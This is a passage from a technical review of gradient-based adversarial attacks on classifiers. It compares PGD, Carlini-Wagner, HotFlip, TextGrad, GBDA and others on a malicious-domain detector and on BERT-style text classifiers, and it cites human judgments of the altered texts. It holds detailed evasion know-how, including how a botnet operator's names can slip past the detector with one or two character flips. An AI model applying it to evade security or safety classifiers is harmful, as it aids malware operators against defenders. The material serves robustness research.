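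An attack may fail after rounding because nearest-token rounding picked the wrong token when another would have worked, or because no single token has the desired effect. Better rounding would help only in the first case. An attacker with just one position to fill could tell the cases apart by trying every token in the vocabulary, but ten positions allow too many combinations to try.

### A curved toy detector

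The second explanation is easy to reproduce by changing the toy detector's formula. The letters keep their embeddings, a = (0,0), b = (1,0) and c = (0,1), and u again stands for a letter's first coordinate. The score of a name is now

0.4 − Σ (u − u²), summed over its letters.

Every letter has u = 0 or u = 1, and u − u² is zero for both. Strings of any length therefore score 0.4, and the detector flags them all.

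Between the letters, at u = 0.5, u − u² is 0.25, so two letters with that value give a score of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which passes. Starting from "aa", PGD with small steps and a large enough budget moves both letters to this point and stops there because the gradient is zero. Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 stops earlier, at about u = 0.28 for each letter, where the score reaches 0. Both attacks succeed on the embeddings but fail on every string the attacker might round to.

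The pairs of u values that pass form a disc around (0.5, 0.5), and its radius, √0.1 or about 0.32, is the tolerance. The four pairs that real letters can produce are the corners of a square, each about 0.71 from the centre, and this distance is the rounding error. For a ten-letter name, the tolerance is 1.45 and the rounding error is 1.58. Although these are close, there is still no string that works, so a near miss in embedding space is not evidence that a working string is close by.

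HotFlip goes wrong here because the gradient mispredicts the effect of changing a whole letter. If the loss is minus the score, its slope at u = 0 is 1, so HotFlip estimates that changing an a to a b will lower the score by 1. The real change is zero. At u = 1 the slope has the opposite sign, so HotFlip estimates that changing the b back will also lower the score by 1. Without a check on the true score, it could alternate between the two letters indefinitely. One forward pass after the flip would reveal the error. PGD's error shows up only after rounding, because until then PGD runs the detector only on points between the letters.

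Real classifiers are not built to have this shape, and HotFlip's success on news texts shows that many of them can be fooled by actual strings. But ordinary training does not control the score between embeddings, because the classifier is trained only on real symbols.

### What success on embeddings implies about strings

A successful attack in embedding space thus shows that the classifier is wrong at some point in that space, but not that any string maps to such a point. A proof that no point within some distance of the original fools the classifier would be more informative, because a string's embeddings are themselves a point in the space, so the proof would cover every string within that distance. The distance must be large enough to include other strings, unlike the radii that Zhang and colleagues studied in BERT-tiny. A failed PGD run is weaker evidence than a proof, since the attack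 may have missed a point that fools the classifier.

Optimizing over continuous embeddings is also easier than optimizing over real tokens. *MEMSAD* (2026), which concerns poisoned entries in the memories of AI agents, considers networks built from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are active, finding the smallest embedding change that reaches a required cosine similarity is a convex problem, which a computer can solve efficiently. Requiring the result to consist of real tokens makes the problem hard, so an attacker who solves the continuous version quickly may still have the harder part left to do.

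The number of changed symbols does not reliably show how much an attack affects the classifier, either. In *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026) attacked a medical image tokenizer in two ways and classified the resulting codes. They measured the classifier by its AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of cases and 0.5 for chance. One attack stopped pushing each vector once its code had changed. It changed 99.3% of the codes but lowered the AUC only from 0.919 to 0.868. The other kept pushing and moved the vectors about twice as far. It changed 98.6% of the codes and lowered the AUC to 0.239. Nearby codes evidently had much the same effect on the classifier. Rounding a text to neighbouring symbols could likewise change most of it with little effect on the classifier.

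These measurements can't be used to rank complete attacks, which requires running the classifier on the finished strings. A gradient that picks the best flip 9% of the time can still lead to a successful search, because the attacker needs only one string that works and can correct mistakes during the search. A rounding method that fails from one vector may succeed from another, with a larger budget, or with several candidate strings to test. For instance, Carlini-Wagner's small changes mostly disappear in direct rounding but can succeed when the attacker also tries different name lengths.

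## Thirty-two attacks on an undefended detector of malicious domain names

Drichel and colleagues ran PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HotFlip against the same detector and the same domain names, which allows a direct comparison. They tested 32 attacks. Thirty of them combine five embedding-space attacks (PGD and AutoAttack, each with an L2 and an L-infinity budget, and Carlini-Wagner) with six ways of rounding the result to a valid name. The other two, HotFlip and MaskDGA, are discrete attacks. MaskDGA uses gradients to find the most influential characters and replaces half the characters in the name.

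### The detector and its training data

The malicious names come from domain generation algorithms, which botnet malware uses to produce pseudo-random names. Most of these names are unregistered, so most lookups of them fail. Drichel and colleagues therefore trained the detector to distinguish generated names from harmless names whose lookups also failed, such as typos. Failed lookups are about a tenth as numerous as lookups overall and reveal less about a network's users. They also usually expose an infected computer before it receives orders.

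The malicious examples came from DGArchive, a collection of names that researchers generated by reverse-engineering malware. Drichel and colleagues took at most 2,350 names from each of 84 algorithms. The harmless examples came from a month of failed lookups at RWTH Aachen University in late 2017, which contained about 35 million different names. They reduced each of these to the part that its owner must register, such as "example" in "www.example.com", which left about 125,000 different names. The full dataset has about 250,000 names, about half of them malicious.

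The detector reads only the registrable part because a botnet operator can freely choose everything around it. *False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) introduced this version. It is a small residual network, meaning that shortcuts carry a convolutional layer's input past that layer.

Drichel and colleagues trained five such detectors on different splits of the data. Each split used 75% of the names for training, 5% to decide when to stop training, and 20% for testing. The attacks altered only the malicious test names, about 25,000 for each detector, none of which had been used to train that detector. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are averages over the five detectors, with each attack at its strongest setting.

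### What the attacker needs

The assumed attacker is a botnet operator who knows the detector's weights, already has an algorithm that generates names, and wants to transform those names so that they pass as harmless. Drichel and colleagues set four goals for the transformation:

1. The detector should classify the new name as benign.
2. The name should satisfy the rules of most registrars.
3. Nobody should have registered it already.
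4. Different original names should rarely turn into the same new name.

An attack may replace a domain name almost entirely, because nobody reads the lookups and so the new name does not have to resemble the old one.

The fourth goal matters because a botnet generates many names so that defenders cannot block them all. If a transformation turns a thousand names into ten, defenders need to block only ten.

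### False-negative rates before and after rounding

Before rounding, each of the five embedding-space attacks fooled the first of the five detectors on 98% to 100% of the names. The next table gives the false-negative rates after rounding with brute force, which tries every length, and with the cutoff rule, which stops at the first padding symbol.

| Attack | Brute force: L2 | Brute force: L-infinity | Brute force: cosine | Cutoff: L2 | Cutoff: L-infinity | Cutoff: cosine |
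|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity budget | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 64.4% | 99.0% |
| PGD, L2 budget | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 79.7% | 62.2% | 90.1% |
| AutoAttack, L-infinity budget | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 70.5% | 99.7% |
| AutoAttack, L2 budget | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 74.6% | 99.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.8% | 89.5% | 97.6% | 12.3% | 10.4% | 15.3% |

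With brute force, PGD fooled the detector almost every time, whichever budget and rounding distance it used. Rounding can improve on the original attack because brute force gives each set of vectors 57 chances to succeed. On the first detector, PGD with an L2 budget succeeded on 98% of names before rounding and on 100% with the best rounding method.

The cutoff rule produces only one name, so more depends on the attack and the rounding distance. Cosine distance worked best and L-infinity worst. Switching from cosine to L-infinity rounding lowered the success rate of PGD with an L-infinity budget by 35 percentage points, far more than the difference between PGD and AutoAttack with that budget. L-infinity rounding under the cutoff rule also succeeded less often at the largest budgets. Drichel and colleagues take this as a sign of a bad attack, since a larger budget should never lower the success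 rate.

Under the cutoff rule, an attack has no effect until its budget is large enough to change at least one symbol, but under the brute-force rule it usually works even with a small budget, because brute force can change the name's length.

Drichel and colleagues count 19 of the 32 attacks as reaching a false-negative rate of about 100%. Small differences among those 19 are not a sound basis for ranking them. The detector has biases from its training data that even crude edits made without gradients can exploit, so a score near 100% does not show that an attack searches well, and the lower scores are more informative.

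### Why Carlini-Wagner collapses under the cutoff rule

Carlini-Wagner fools the detector almost every time before rounding, but only 12.3% of the time after L2 rounding with the cutoff rule. With the same rounding, the detector gives the resulting names an average probability of being malicious of 6% after PGD with an L-infinity budget, compared with 82% after Carlini-Wagner.

Rounding undoes most of Carlini-Wagner's changes. The finished names differ from the originals by an average of 0.58 edits, and a changed name must contain at least one edit, so at least 42% of the names were unchanged. The true share is probably much higher, because the finished names lie an average L2 distance of only 0.41 from the originals in embedding space, while a single HotFlip flip moves a name by 2.71. If every altered name had moved that far, only about 15% of the names would have changed.

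For an average HotFlip flip, the halfway point to the new symbol is about 1.36 from the original symbol, although the vector may become nearer to a third symbol before it gets that far. Carlini-Wagner is unlikely to move one position that far, because its distance penalty favours several smaller movements, as in the toy detector.

Raising the confidence κ solved this problem in the toy detector but not here, even at 100, the highest value tested. The detector's logits may change so steeply between symbols that a short movement gives the required margin. Alternatively, the attack may have run out of steps before reaching that margin.

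The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Drichel and colleagues' attacks were succeeding with a limit of 50 steps, so they did not tune it. That is reasonable for testing a defence, where one successful version of each attack is enough, but the results don't show how Carlini-Wagner would perform under the cutoff rule with a longer run. More steps could help it reach a high confidence, or could help it find an even smaller change, which rounding would erase.

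Brute force raises Carlini-Wagner's false-negative rate to 99.8% with L2 rounding, but much of this success comes from the change in length. Names that Drichel and colleagues lengthened with a repeated letter, without attacking the embeddings, fooled the detector nearly as often. Running the length search on unaltered embeddings would show how much Carlini-Wagner adds. Without that control, the 12.3% is the better guide to what the small embedding changes achieve once they are converted to symbols.

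### How many names the detector misses anyway

Even 12.3% overstates Carlini-Wagner's effect, because the detector misses some malicious names without any attack. Drichel and Meyer found that the same kind of detector caught 99.98% of malicious names when given full domain names. It caught 88.8%, missing 11.2%, when given only the registrable part, with each such part appearing only once in the data. The attacked detectors also read only the registrable part, so they probably miss a similar share without any attack.

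That test used a different selection of names, but the attack results give a second estimate of the miss rate without an attack. With the cutoff rule and L-infinity rounding, Carlini-Wagner made an average of 0.054 edits per name, so at most 5.4% of the names changed. The detector classified the rest as it would have without an attack. It missed 10.4% of all the names, so the rate without an attack must be between 5.0% and 15.8%. It is probably close to 10.4%, because the few altered names had usually changed very little.

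Both estimates suggest that Carlini-Wagner with L2 rounding and the cutoff rule added only one or two percentage points, meaning that the attack fooled the detector on perhaps 1% to 2% of the names it would otherwise have caught. Cosine rounding added four or five points.

The ordinary miss rate depends on the data, so a figure from another study is only a rough substitute. In *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) trained the same type of residual network on names from 2017 to 2019, with lists of popular websites as the harmless examples. The network missed 5.7% of malicious names from 2020 and 8.5% of those from 2025, as malware developers introduced new algorithms. Most of the difference between 5.7% and the miss rate under Carlini-Wagner, which is about twice as high, would come from the choice of data.

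This correction hardly matters for the successful attacks. If the detector misses 10.4% of malicious names without an attack, HotFlip's false-negative rate of 94.0% with one flip means that it fooled the detector on about 93% of the remaining names.

### HotFlip with one to five flips

HotFlip needed very few changes. The table gives the false-negative rate, the average L2 distance from the original name in embedding space, and the share of outputs that were distinct.

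| Flips | False-negative rate | Embedding distance | Different names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 2.71 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 3.90 | 99.7% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 4.79 | 99.5% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 5.52 | 98.9% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 6.15 | 97.6% |

The second flip is more useful to a botnet operator than a 5.5-point gain sounds. Out of 1,000 malicious names, the detector would still flag about 60 after one flip but only about 5 after two. Even those 60 might not stand out, because in Drichel and Meyer's test the detector wrongly flagged 105 of every 1,000 harmless names (10.5%). If the false-alarm rate was similar here, the detector was less likely to flag a malicious name with one changed character than a harmless name.

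MaskDGA also reached 99.5%, but it replaced half the characters. Both attacks use gradients from the same detector, so the difference comes from how they choose the changes. MaskDGA sets the number of replacements in advance, based on the length of the name, whereas HotFlip can be used to find how few are enough.

The embedding distances grow almost exactly with the square root of the number of flips, as expected if each flip changes a different position by about the same amount. Five flips of 2.71 each would give 2.71 × √5, or 6.06, and the measured distance is 6.15. For PGD with an L-infinity budget, L2 rounding and the cutoff rule, the same calculation gives about 1.7 per edit (6.18 divided by the square root of 12.7 edits). This estimate is rough because the number of edits varies from name to name, but it is consistent with the fact that rounding tends to choose nearby symbols and HotFlip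 does not.

HotFlip's results also help explain why so many other attacks succeed. Changing one well-chosen character is enough to evade the detector for 94% of the names, so an attack that replaces a dozen characters has many chances to include a damaging change. Carlini-Wagner fails under the cutoff rule because it often changes no characters, even though a damaging one-character change almost always exists.

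### Usable names and the number of edits

A false-negative rate counts a name each time the attack produces it, even if the attack has produced it before. Drichel and colleagues therefore also report the share of usable names, which fool the detector and do not repeat an earlier output. Different measures favour different attacks:

| Attack | False-negative rate | Usable names | Average edits |
|---|---|---|---|
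| PGD, L-infinity budget, brute force, L2 rounding | 100.0% | 100.0% | 51.2 |
| PGD, L-infinity budget, cutoff, cosine rounding | 99.0% | 98.9% | 13.0 |
| AutoAttack, L2 budget, brute force, cosine rounding | 100.0% | 98.8% | 26.7 |
| AutoAttack, L2 budget, cutoff, cosine rounding | 99.7% | 45.0% | 12.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner, brute force, L2 rounding | 99.8% | 99.7% | 36.4 |
| HotFlip, one flip | 94.0% | about 94% | 1 |
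| HotFlip, two flips | 99.5% | 99.2% to 99.5% | 2 |

(The usable shares for HotFlip follow from its false-negative rate and its share of different names.)

With the cutoff rule and cosine rounding, the detector's false-negative rate is 99.7% against AutoAttack and 99.0% against PGD. But only 45.0% of AutoAttack's outputs are usable, compared with 98.9% of PGD's. HotFlip with a single flip fools the detector less often than either attack but produces about twice as many usable names as AutoAttack.

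The repeats seem to come from combining AutoAttack with the cutoff rule. With brute force, 98.8% of AutoAttack's outputs are usable, so the attack does not return the same vectors for every name. The cutoff rule often produces short names, which are more likely to coincide. Across all the attacks, the most common length among successful names was seven characters, the minimum. But PGD rarely produced repeats under the same rule, so short names do not fully explain them. AutoAttack may also push the first few positions of many names towards the same symbols.

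HotFlip shows a much smaller effect of this kind. With five flips, 97.6% of its outputs are distinct, so at most that share can be usable, less than with two flips. Names from one algorithm may differ in only a few characters, which additional flips can overwrite.

How much the repeats matter depends on the operator's needs. An attack with 45% usable names still turns 1,000 names into about 450 different ones that pass. The operator has to register only a few of them, but the defenders have to block only about 450 names instead of 1,000. The usable share also leaves out the third goal, because Drichel and colleagues did not check whether the names were already registered. They relied on the minimum length to make that unlikely.

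The attacks differ most clearly in the number of edits they make. PGD with L2 rounding and brute force makes 51.2 edits on average, effectively replacing the name, which can have at most 63 characters. HotFlip needs only one or two edits. The difference doesn't matter to the operator in this threat model, but this version of PGD would be unsuitable for a task where the altered input must stay close to the original.

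The figures do not show how PGD would perform if it too were limited to two edits. Drichel and colleagues varied PGD's embedding budget but not the number of characters it could change, and the table gives each attack at its strongest. Xu and colleagues did limit PGD and a greedy attack to the same number of edge changes on graphs, and the two performed similarly. For domain names, the evidence supports only the conclusion that HotFlip needs far fewer edits than the successful versions of PGD, and that both fool the detector nearly every time when edits are unlimited.

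### Other detectors and later tests

All of these numbers come from one task, and most come from one architecture, a residual network. Drichel and colleagues report similar vulnerability in a recurrent network and a different convolutional network, so the results are less likely to depend on a peculiarity of the residual network. But all three architectures classified domain names, which are short strings with a small alphabet and no meaning to preserve. Reviews are longer, use a larger vocabulary, and have a meaning that an attack must preserve.

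No other group appears to have repeated the comparison. *A Systematic Literature Review of Adversarial Domain Generation and Defense* (Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez, 2026) covers 32 studies published from 2016 to 2025. Only four used white-box gradients, and only the one by Drichel and colleagues included PGD, Carlini-Wagner and HotFlip. That study is also one of four that the review rates as highly reproducible, because its code is public, although none of the 32 gives the random seeds needed to repeat a run exactly. Only five of the 32 report how often an attack produces duplicate names, so other studies could have an unmeasured gap between raw success and usable names.

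In the closest later test, Pelayo-Benedet and Rodríguez (2026), in *The Simpler, the Stealthier*, ran MaskDGA against two detectors trained on popular websites and DGArchive names. MaskDGA's names evaded the convolutional detector 1.9% of the time and the recurrent one 7.9% of the time. Unaltered names from Qakbot, a real malware family, evaded them more often, at 5.5% and 12.4% respectively.

This is consistent with the 99.5% that Drichel and colleagues found, because the two tests give the attacker different knowledge. The original MaskDGA computes gradients on a substitute model and relies on the altered names also fooling the real detector. Drichel and colleagues gave it the gradients of the detector under attack. They also tested names that MaskDGA had already produced for other models, and these fooled their detector 78.0% of the time.

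The same ready-made attack can therefore succeed on most names against one detector and on almost none against another. The two studies used different harmless examples and different detectors, and either difference could explain the gap. White-box results avoid the problem of transfer, but they apply only to an attacker who has the weights of the exact detector in use.

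## Tests in which the meaning must survive and people judge the result

Rounded PGD could fool the domain-name detector almost every time because nobody had to recognise the name afterwards. But an altered review has to keep its meaning, or the classifier's output for it shows little about the original. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, therefore say that a good adversarial text must fool the classifier, resemble the original, read naturally and keep its correct label.

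An altered image that looks the same as the original normally keeps its label, but a similar text may not. Replacing the single word "amazing" with "awful" can turn a positive review negative, and a classifier that then changes its answer is right.

### Six attacks at the same accuracy

Most attacks can fool a classifier more often if they damage the text more. To compare them fairly, Xu and colleagues tuned each attack until the classifier's accuracy fell to roughly the same level, and then measured how far the texts had changed. They tested six attacks:

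- FGM moves the embeddings by the sign of the gradient, FGVM moves them by the gradient itself, and DeepFool steps towards the class boundary. All three then round every word to its nearest neighbour.
- TYC also finds nearest neighbours, but swaps them into the text one at a time, starting with the most vulnerable words.
- HotFlip replaces whole words, up to a limit of between one and seven.
- TextFooler, the only black-box attack, swaps words for near-synonyms and checks that the sentence stays similar.

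The table shows the results for a recurrent network with attention, which learns how much weight to give each word. It classified Yelp reviews of up to 50 words and was 96.8% accurate before the attacks. BLEU measures word overlap with the original on a scale from 0 to 100. Semantic similarity is the cosine between sentence embeddings, multiplied by 100.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU | Semantic similarity |
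|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 |
| FGVM | 77.8% | 4.6 | −20.9 |
| DeepFool | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 |

The three attacks that round every word left almost nothing of the original text. Even at a gentler setting, where the classifier was still 93% to 95% accurate, the texts that fooled it had BLEU scores of only 20 to 35. HotFlip scored 92.6 at a similar accuracy.

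TYC helps to explain the gap. It also uses nearest neighbours, but it replaces only as many words as it needs to, and its BLEU score is about ten times as high. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from changing every word at once rather than from rounding itself. HotFlip still did better than TYC, perhaps because it chooses each substitute by its estimated effect on the loss.

Rounding can also go from harmless to destructive over a narrow range of settings. Against a convolutional network that was 94.3% accurate on unaltered reviews, FGVM reduced accuracy to 93.4% with a BLEU score of 89.0. When it was tuned to reduce accuracy to 82.6%, the BLEU score fell to 20.6. Word distances like those in BERT-tiny would produce such a jump.

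Xu and colleagues tested neither PGD nor Carlini-Wagner, so these results don't show how either would have performed. The rounding attacks ran for five steps and could change any number of words. A PGD attack that perturbed only a few words, or tested several rounded texts and kept the best, might have preserved far more of the meaning.

TextFooler kept the meaning best, but its similarity checks limited its attacks. Against the convolutional network, it could not bring accuracy below about 87% at any setting, while HotFlip lowered it to 70.8%. HotFlip was also faster, taking 0.3 seconds per short review and 0.6 seconds per review of up to 200 words. TextFooler took 1.0 and 8.0 seconds, and TYC took 1.2 and 13.8 seconds.

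### Rounding one symbol at a time

Fursov and colleagues compared rounding and HotFlip using a more equal number of edits. Their FGSM baseline perturbs one randomly chosen token and rounds the result to the nearest token, while HotFlip chooses both the position and the replacement. They attacked a recurrent network on four text datasets and three sets of records. Each token in the records stands for a bank transaction or a drug and its cost, so no sentence has to stay readable.

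Their score for each input is 1 divided by the number of edits if the attack changes the prediction, and 0 if it doesn't. An attack that always succeeds with one edit would get the maximum score of 1.

| Data | Rounded FGSM: score | HotFlip: score | Rounded FGSM: average edits | HotFlip: average edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 0.66 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.26 |
| TREC questions | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.29 |
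| SST-2 film reviews | 0.63 | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.96 |
| MR film reviews | 0.57 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Health records | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.42 | 1.91 |
| Transactions, age | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Transactions, gender | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

HotFlip did better on all seven, but by 0.13 or less on five of them. FGSM picks its position at random, so some of the remaining gap must come from the choice of position, though on the gender data almost any position would work.

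The large gap on the age data has a different cause, which is that rounding undid FGSM's changes, as it did Carlini-Wagner's on domain names under the cutoff rule. This explains most of FGSM's failures here. It made an average of 0.33 edits, so at least two thirds of the sequences came back unchanged. The attack often worked on the rest. If each of those had one edit, a score of 0.18 means a little over half of them fooled the classifier.

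The score doesn't measure whether the meaning survives. HotFlip turned the question "how did socrates die" into "fear did socrates die", which counts as a perfect one-word attack. Grammar isn't a concern for health records or bank transactions, but other limits apply. For example, a bank customer can add a transaction to the history but can't delete an old one.

Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, tested the effect of such limits with an attack called CASCADA. It encodes the whole sequence as a vector and moves the vector by gradient descent. Its objective resembles Carlini-Wagner's, adding a weighted penalty for the estimated number of edits to the classifier's score. A trained decoder then writes a new sequence, so the attack doesn't round each token separately.

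On news items, CASCADA lowered accuracy by 62 points both with no restriction and when it could only add tokens. For this attack, at least, the rule about valid changes affected only the amount of editing, which rose from 39% of the sequence's length to 51%.

HotFlip lowered accuracy by 67 points on the same news items while changing 22% of their length. On health insurance records it lowered accuracy by 92 points, compared with 26 for CASCADA. On bank transactions CASCADA lowered accuracy more, by 32 points compared with 26, but it made about twice as many edits. HotFlip's sequences scored as less natural under a language model on all three datasets. These were transfer attacks, built using a separate recurrent network and tested on a logistic regression classifier, so they are weaker evidence about white-box strength.

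### What people made of the altered texts

Xu and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge texts from their three best attacks (TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler). For each attack and accuracy level, the workers saw 25 texts that had gone from positive to negative and 25 that had gone the other way. They rated how well each text paraphrased the original and how naturally it read. They also marked its sentiment as positive or negative, or said they could not tell.

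On the short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced good paraphrases. HotFlip's were poor despite its high BLEU score. HotFlip's texts read almost as naturally as the originals when the classifier was still about 90% accurate, but less naturally at about 70%. At about 70%, people found TextFooler's texts slightly more natural than the originals.

HotFlip, TextFooler and TYC all sometimes changed the sentiment that people perceived. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks in a way "cheat" by reversing a review's meaning instead of exposing a mistake in the classifier. This was clearest on short Yelp reviews, which tend to use blunt words such as "awesome" or "awful". HotFlip and TextFooler preserved the sentiment better than TYC.

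Oddly, the workers agreed more with the original sentiment when HotFlip and TextFooler were tuned to be stronger. This may be chance, since each group had only 50 texts. It may also be that an attack limited to one word succeeds mainly on reviews whose sentiment depends on that word.

Restricting which words can replace others can prevent such reversals, but it may leave few successful attacks. Ebrahimi and colleagues applied such restrictions to word-level HotFlip on a film-review classifier. A substitute had to have the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8. They also ruled out replacing very common words and swapping a word for another form of itself. HotFlip then found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two flips, 2% of the correctly classified sentences.

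In one of them, a reviewer calls "enigma" a good name for a film so "deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" fooled the classifier, although it made the sentence, if anything, more positive about the name and no less negative about the film. The classifier was really mistaken here, but the low count shows that such mistakes were rare under these rules.

Without those rules, replacing one word fools a classifier much more often. In Xu and colleagues' test on film reviews, a single HotFlip replacement reduced accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%. If the attack never corrected a wrong answer, it fooled the classifier on about 62% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. The two tests used different classifiers, but that seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 2% and 62%.

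Human ratings are harder to interpret when the attack rarely works. In *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues, 2021), five workers labelled each of 200 film-review sentences altered by several attacks. Their majority votes were about 70% accurate for every attack and 72% for HotFlip. But HotFlip had only reduced the accuracy of RoBERTa, a larger relative of BERT, from 94% to 92%, so most of the sentences it altered had probably not fooled the model. The paper also gives no human accuracy for unaltered sentences, so we can't tell how much meaning the attacks destroyed.

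### TextGrad against HotFlip with the same number of edits

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad, their version of PGD for word changes, with HotFlip on a BERT classifier of film reviews. Both attacks took their substitutes from the same language model, which proposes up to 50 candidates at each position. The researchers also ran a greedy black-box attack with the same source of substitutes. It ranks the words by importance, then measures the true effect of each candidate and keeps the best.

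The table gives success rates for different limits on the share of words changed.

| Words that may change | HotFlip | Greedy | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 49.2% | 56.8% |
| 15% | 39.8% | 68.5% | 77.7% |
| 20% | 49.7% | 80.8% | 88.7% |
| 25% | 56.1% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| 30% | 60.0% | 90.1% | 95.8% |

TextGrad with a limit of 10% did as well as HotFlip with a limit of 25%. Part of its advantage comes from making several attempts. At the 25% limit, its success rate was 90.3% without restarts and 78.3% without restarts or random sampling, still well above HotFlip's 56.1%.

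The greedy attack also beat HotFlip, even though it used no gradients. Measuring the true loss evidently worked better than estimating it, which fits the earlier finding that gradients are better for narrowing down the candidates than for making the final choice. The gap was larger on RoBERTa, where HotFlip succeeded on 23.3% of reviews and the greedy attack on 91.1%. On AG's News the two were much closer, at 52.1% and 62.4%, so HotFlip's weakness depends on the task as well as the model.

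This is nearly the reverse of the domain-name result, where HotFlip could choose any symbol and one flip was enough for 94% of the names. When the attack must choose from a short list of plausible words and can make only a limited number of edits, there are fewer good flips, and an error in the gradient's ranking matters more.

Many of TextGrad's successes may not be genuine. Hou and colleagues took 100 film reviews on which both TextGrad and BAE-R, a black-box attack, had succeeded, and asked four people to label the altered versions as positive or negative. On average, they gave the original label to 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE-R's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People therefore agreed with the fooled classifier more often than not, which suggests that the attacks often reversed the sentiment rather than just making it unclear.

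If the same share applied to all of TextGrad's successes, its success rate would fall from 93.5% to about 41%. This estimate is rough because the sample left out reviews that BAE-R could not attack. The human test did not include HotFlip, so we don't know whether it or TextGrad would have the higher success rate if only label-preserving texts counted. TextGrad's filter for antonyms and its preference for fluent text were evidently not enough to preserve the label.

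### One attack with three success rates

GBDA penalises unnatural wording and changed meaning instead of limiting edits. Its reported success rates vary widely. On AG's News, Guo and colleagues reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5%, a success rate of about 97%. Hou and colleagues measured a success rate of 70.3% on the same dataset. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured 42.1% in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*.

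The strength of the penalty on changed meaning probably explains much of this. The texts from Guo and colleagues had an average similarity of 0.82 to the originals, and those from Abad Rocamora and colleagues 0.93, both measured with the same kind of sentence embedding. Hou and colleagues set the similarity weight to 200, the top of the range that GBDA's developers had recommended, because lower weights produced very poor texts. A success rate for GBDA therefore means little without the similarity at which it was measured.

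A high similarity score doesn't guarantee the same meaning either. One of the successes that Guo and colleagues present is an attack on a model that decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The first sentence says that pesticide levels should stay below official limits where these exist. The second originally said there is "no assigned value" for the maximum level, and GBDA changed "no" to "varying". The model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, which is arguably correct for the new sentence.

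The penalty for unnatural wording visibly reduces nonsense words, but it doesn't ensure that the meaning survives. Without the penalty, GBDA replaced "Brussels" with "Uber" in a headline about Turkey moving closer to Brussels, and filled the article with fragments such as "Thecom" and "accessrage". With it, the words were real, but the attack replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona" in a sentence about accession talks. The penalty relies on a language model, which can rate a sentence as fluent even if it is no longer about the same thing.

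The extra models make GBDA slow. Guo and colleagues report about 20 seconds per text. On film reviews, Hou and colleagues measured 11.4 seconds for GBDA and 3.7 for TextGrad.

### When the number of queries is limited

A thorough search is less useful to an attacker who can run the classifier only a few times. In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, greedy search with HowNet substitutes fooled BERT on 93.2% of Yelp reviews but needed an average of 3,668 queries, because it tried every position at every step. Ranking the words once and then working down the list succeeded on 92.3% with 344 queries. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length for the greedy search but only linearly for the ranked search, so ranking saves the most queries on long texts.

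They also tried ranking the words by the size of the gradient, which needs only one backward pass. With word-embedding substitutes, this succeeded as often as ranking them by masking each word in turn (33.2%) and cut the average number of queries from 187 to 55. With HowNet, it succeeded on only 77.6%, compared with 72.3% for words taken in random order. With WordNet, it was no better than random order. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to a word's embedding, but every swap changes the embedding by a large amount.

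Particle swarm optimisation, which evolves a population of altered texts, was only 1.2% more successful on average than a beam search of width 8 and needed about six times as many queries. It would look like the better search if the comparison set no common limit on queries.

Yoo and colleagues warn that many published comparisons change the constraints as well as the search method. TextFooler's developers, for example, compared it with an older genetic attack that used a different filter on the finished texts.

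### Changing characters instead of words

A reader can usually recognise a word with a typo, so character edits can preserve a text's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues checked this with 600 news items that their character-based classifier had labelled correctly, 150 from each class. They used HotFlip to alter half of the items so that the classifier mislabelled every altered one. At least three crowd workers then labelled each item. Their median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered items and 85.71% on the altered ones.

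This is much stronger evidence that the label survives than any of the word-level tests provide. The task makes the label easier to preserve, because the topic of a news item is usually clear from many words, while the sentiment of a short review can depend on one. The rule against producing another vocabulary word also helped by preventing edits such as changing "good" to "food".

But character-level HotFlip needs a classifier that reads characters. BERT and most other current language models read tokens, and a single typo can change how a word splits into tokens. The gradient at the old tokens then doesn't directly estimate the effect of the new ones. Xu and colleagues tested only whole-word flips because their word-based classifiers would have treated every misspelling as an unknown word.

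Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid gradients altogether in an attack called Charmer, which works as follows:

1. Put a space in place of each character, and in each gap between characters, one at a time, and measure the loss. (Where there is already a space, delete it.)
2. Keep the few positions with the highest loss.
3. At those positions, try every character in the alphabet, as well as deletion, and keep the text with the highest loss.
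4. Stop if the classifier is wrong. Otherwise return to step 1 with the new text.

The first step avoids most of the classifier runs. A text of 200 characters has 401 places for an edit, counting the gaps. With an alphabet of 100 characters, trying every option would take about 40,500 runs per edit, compared with about 2,400 if the attacker keeps only 20 positions.

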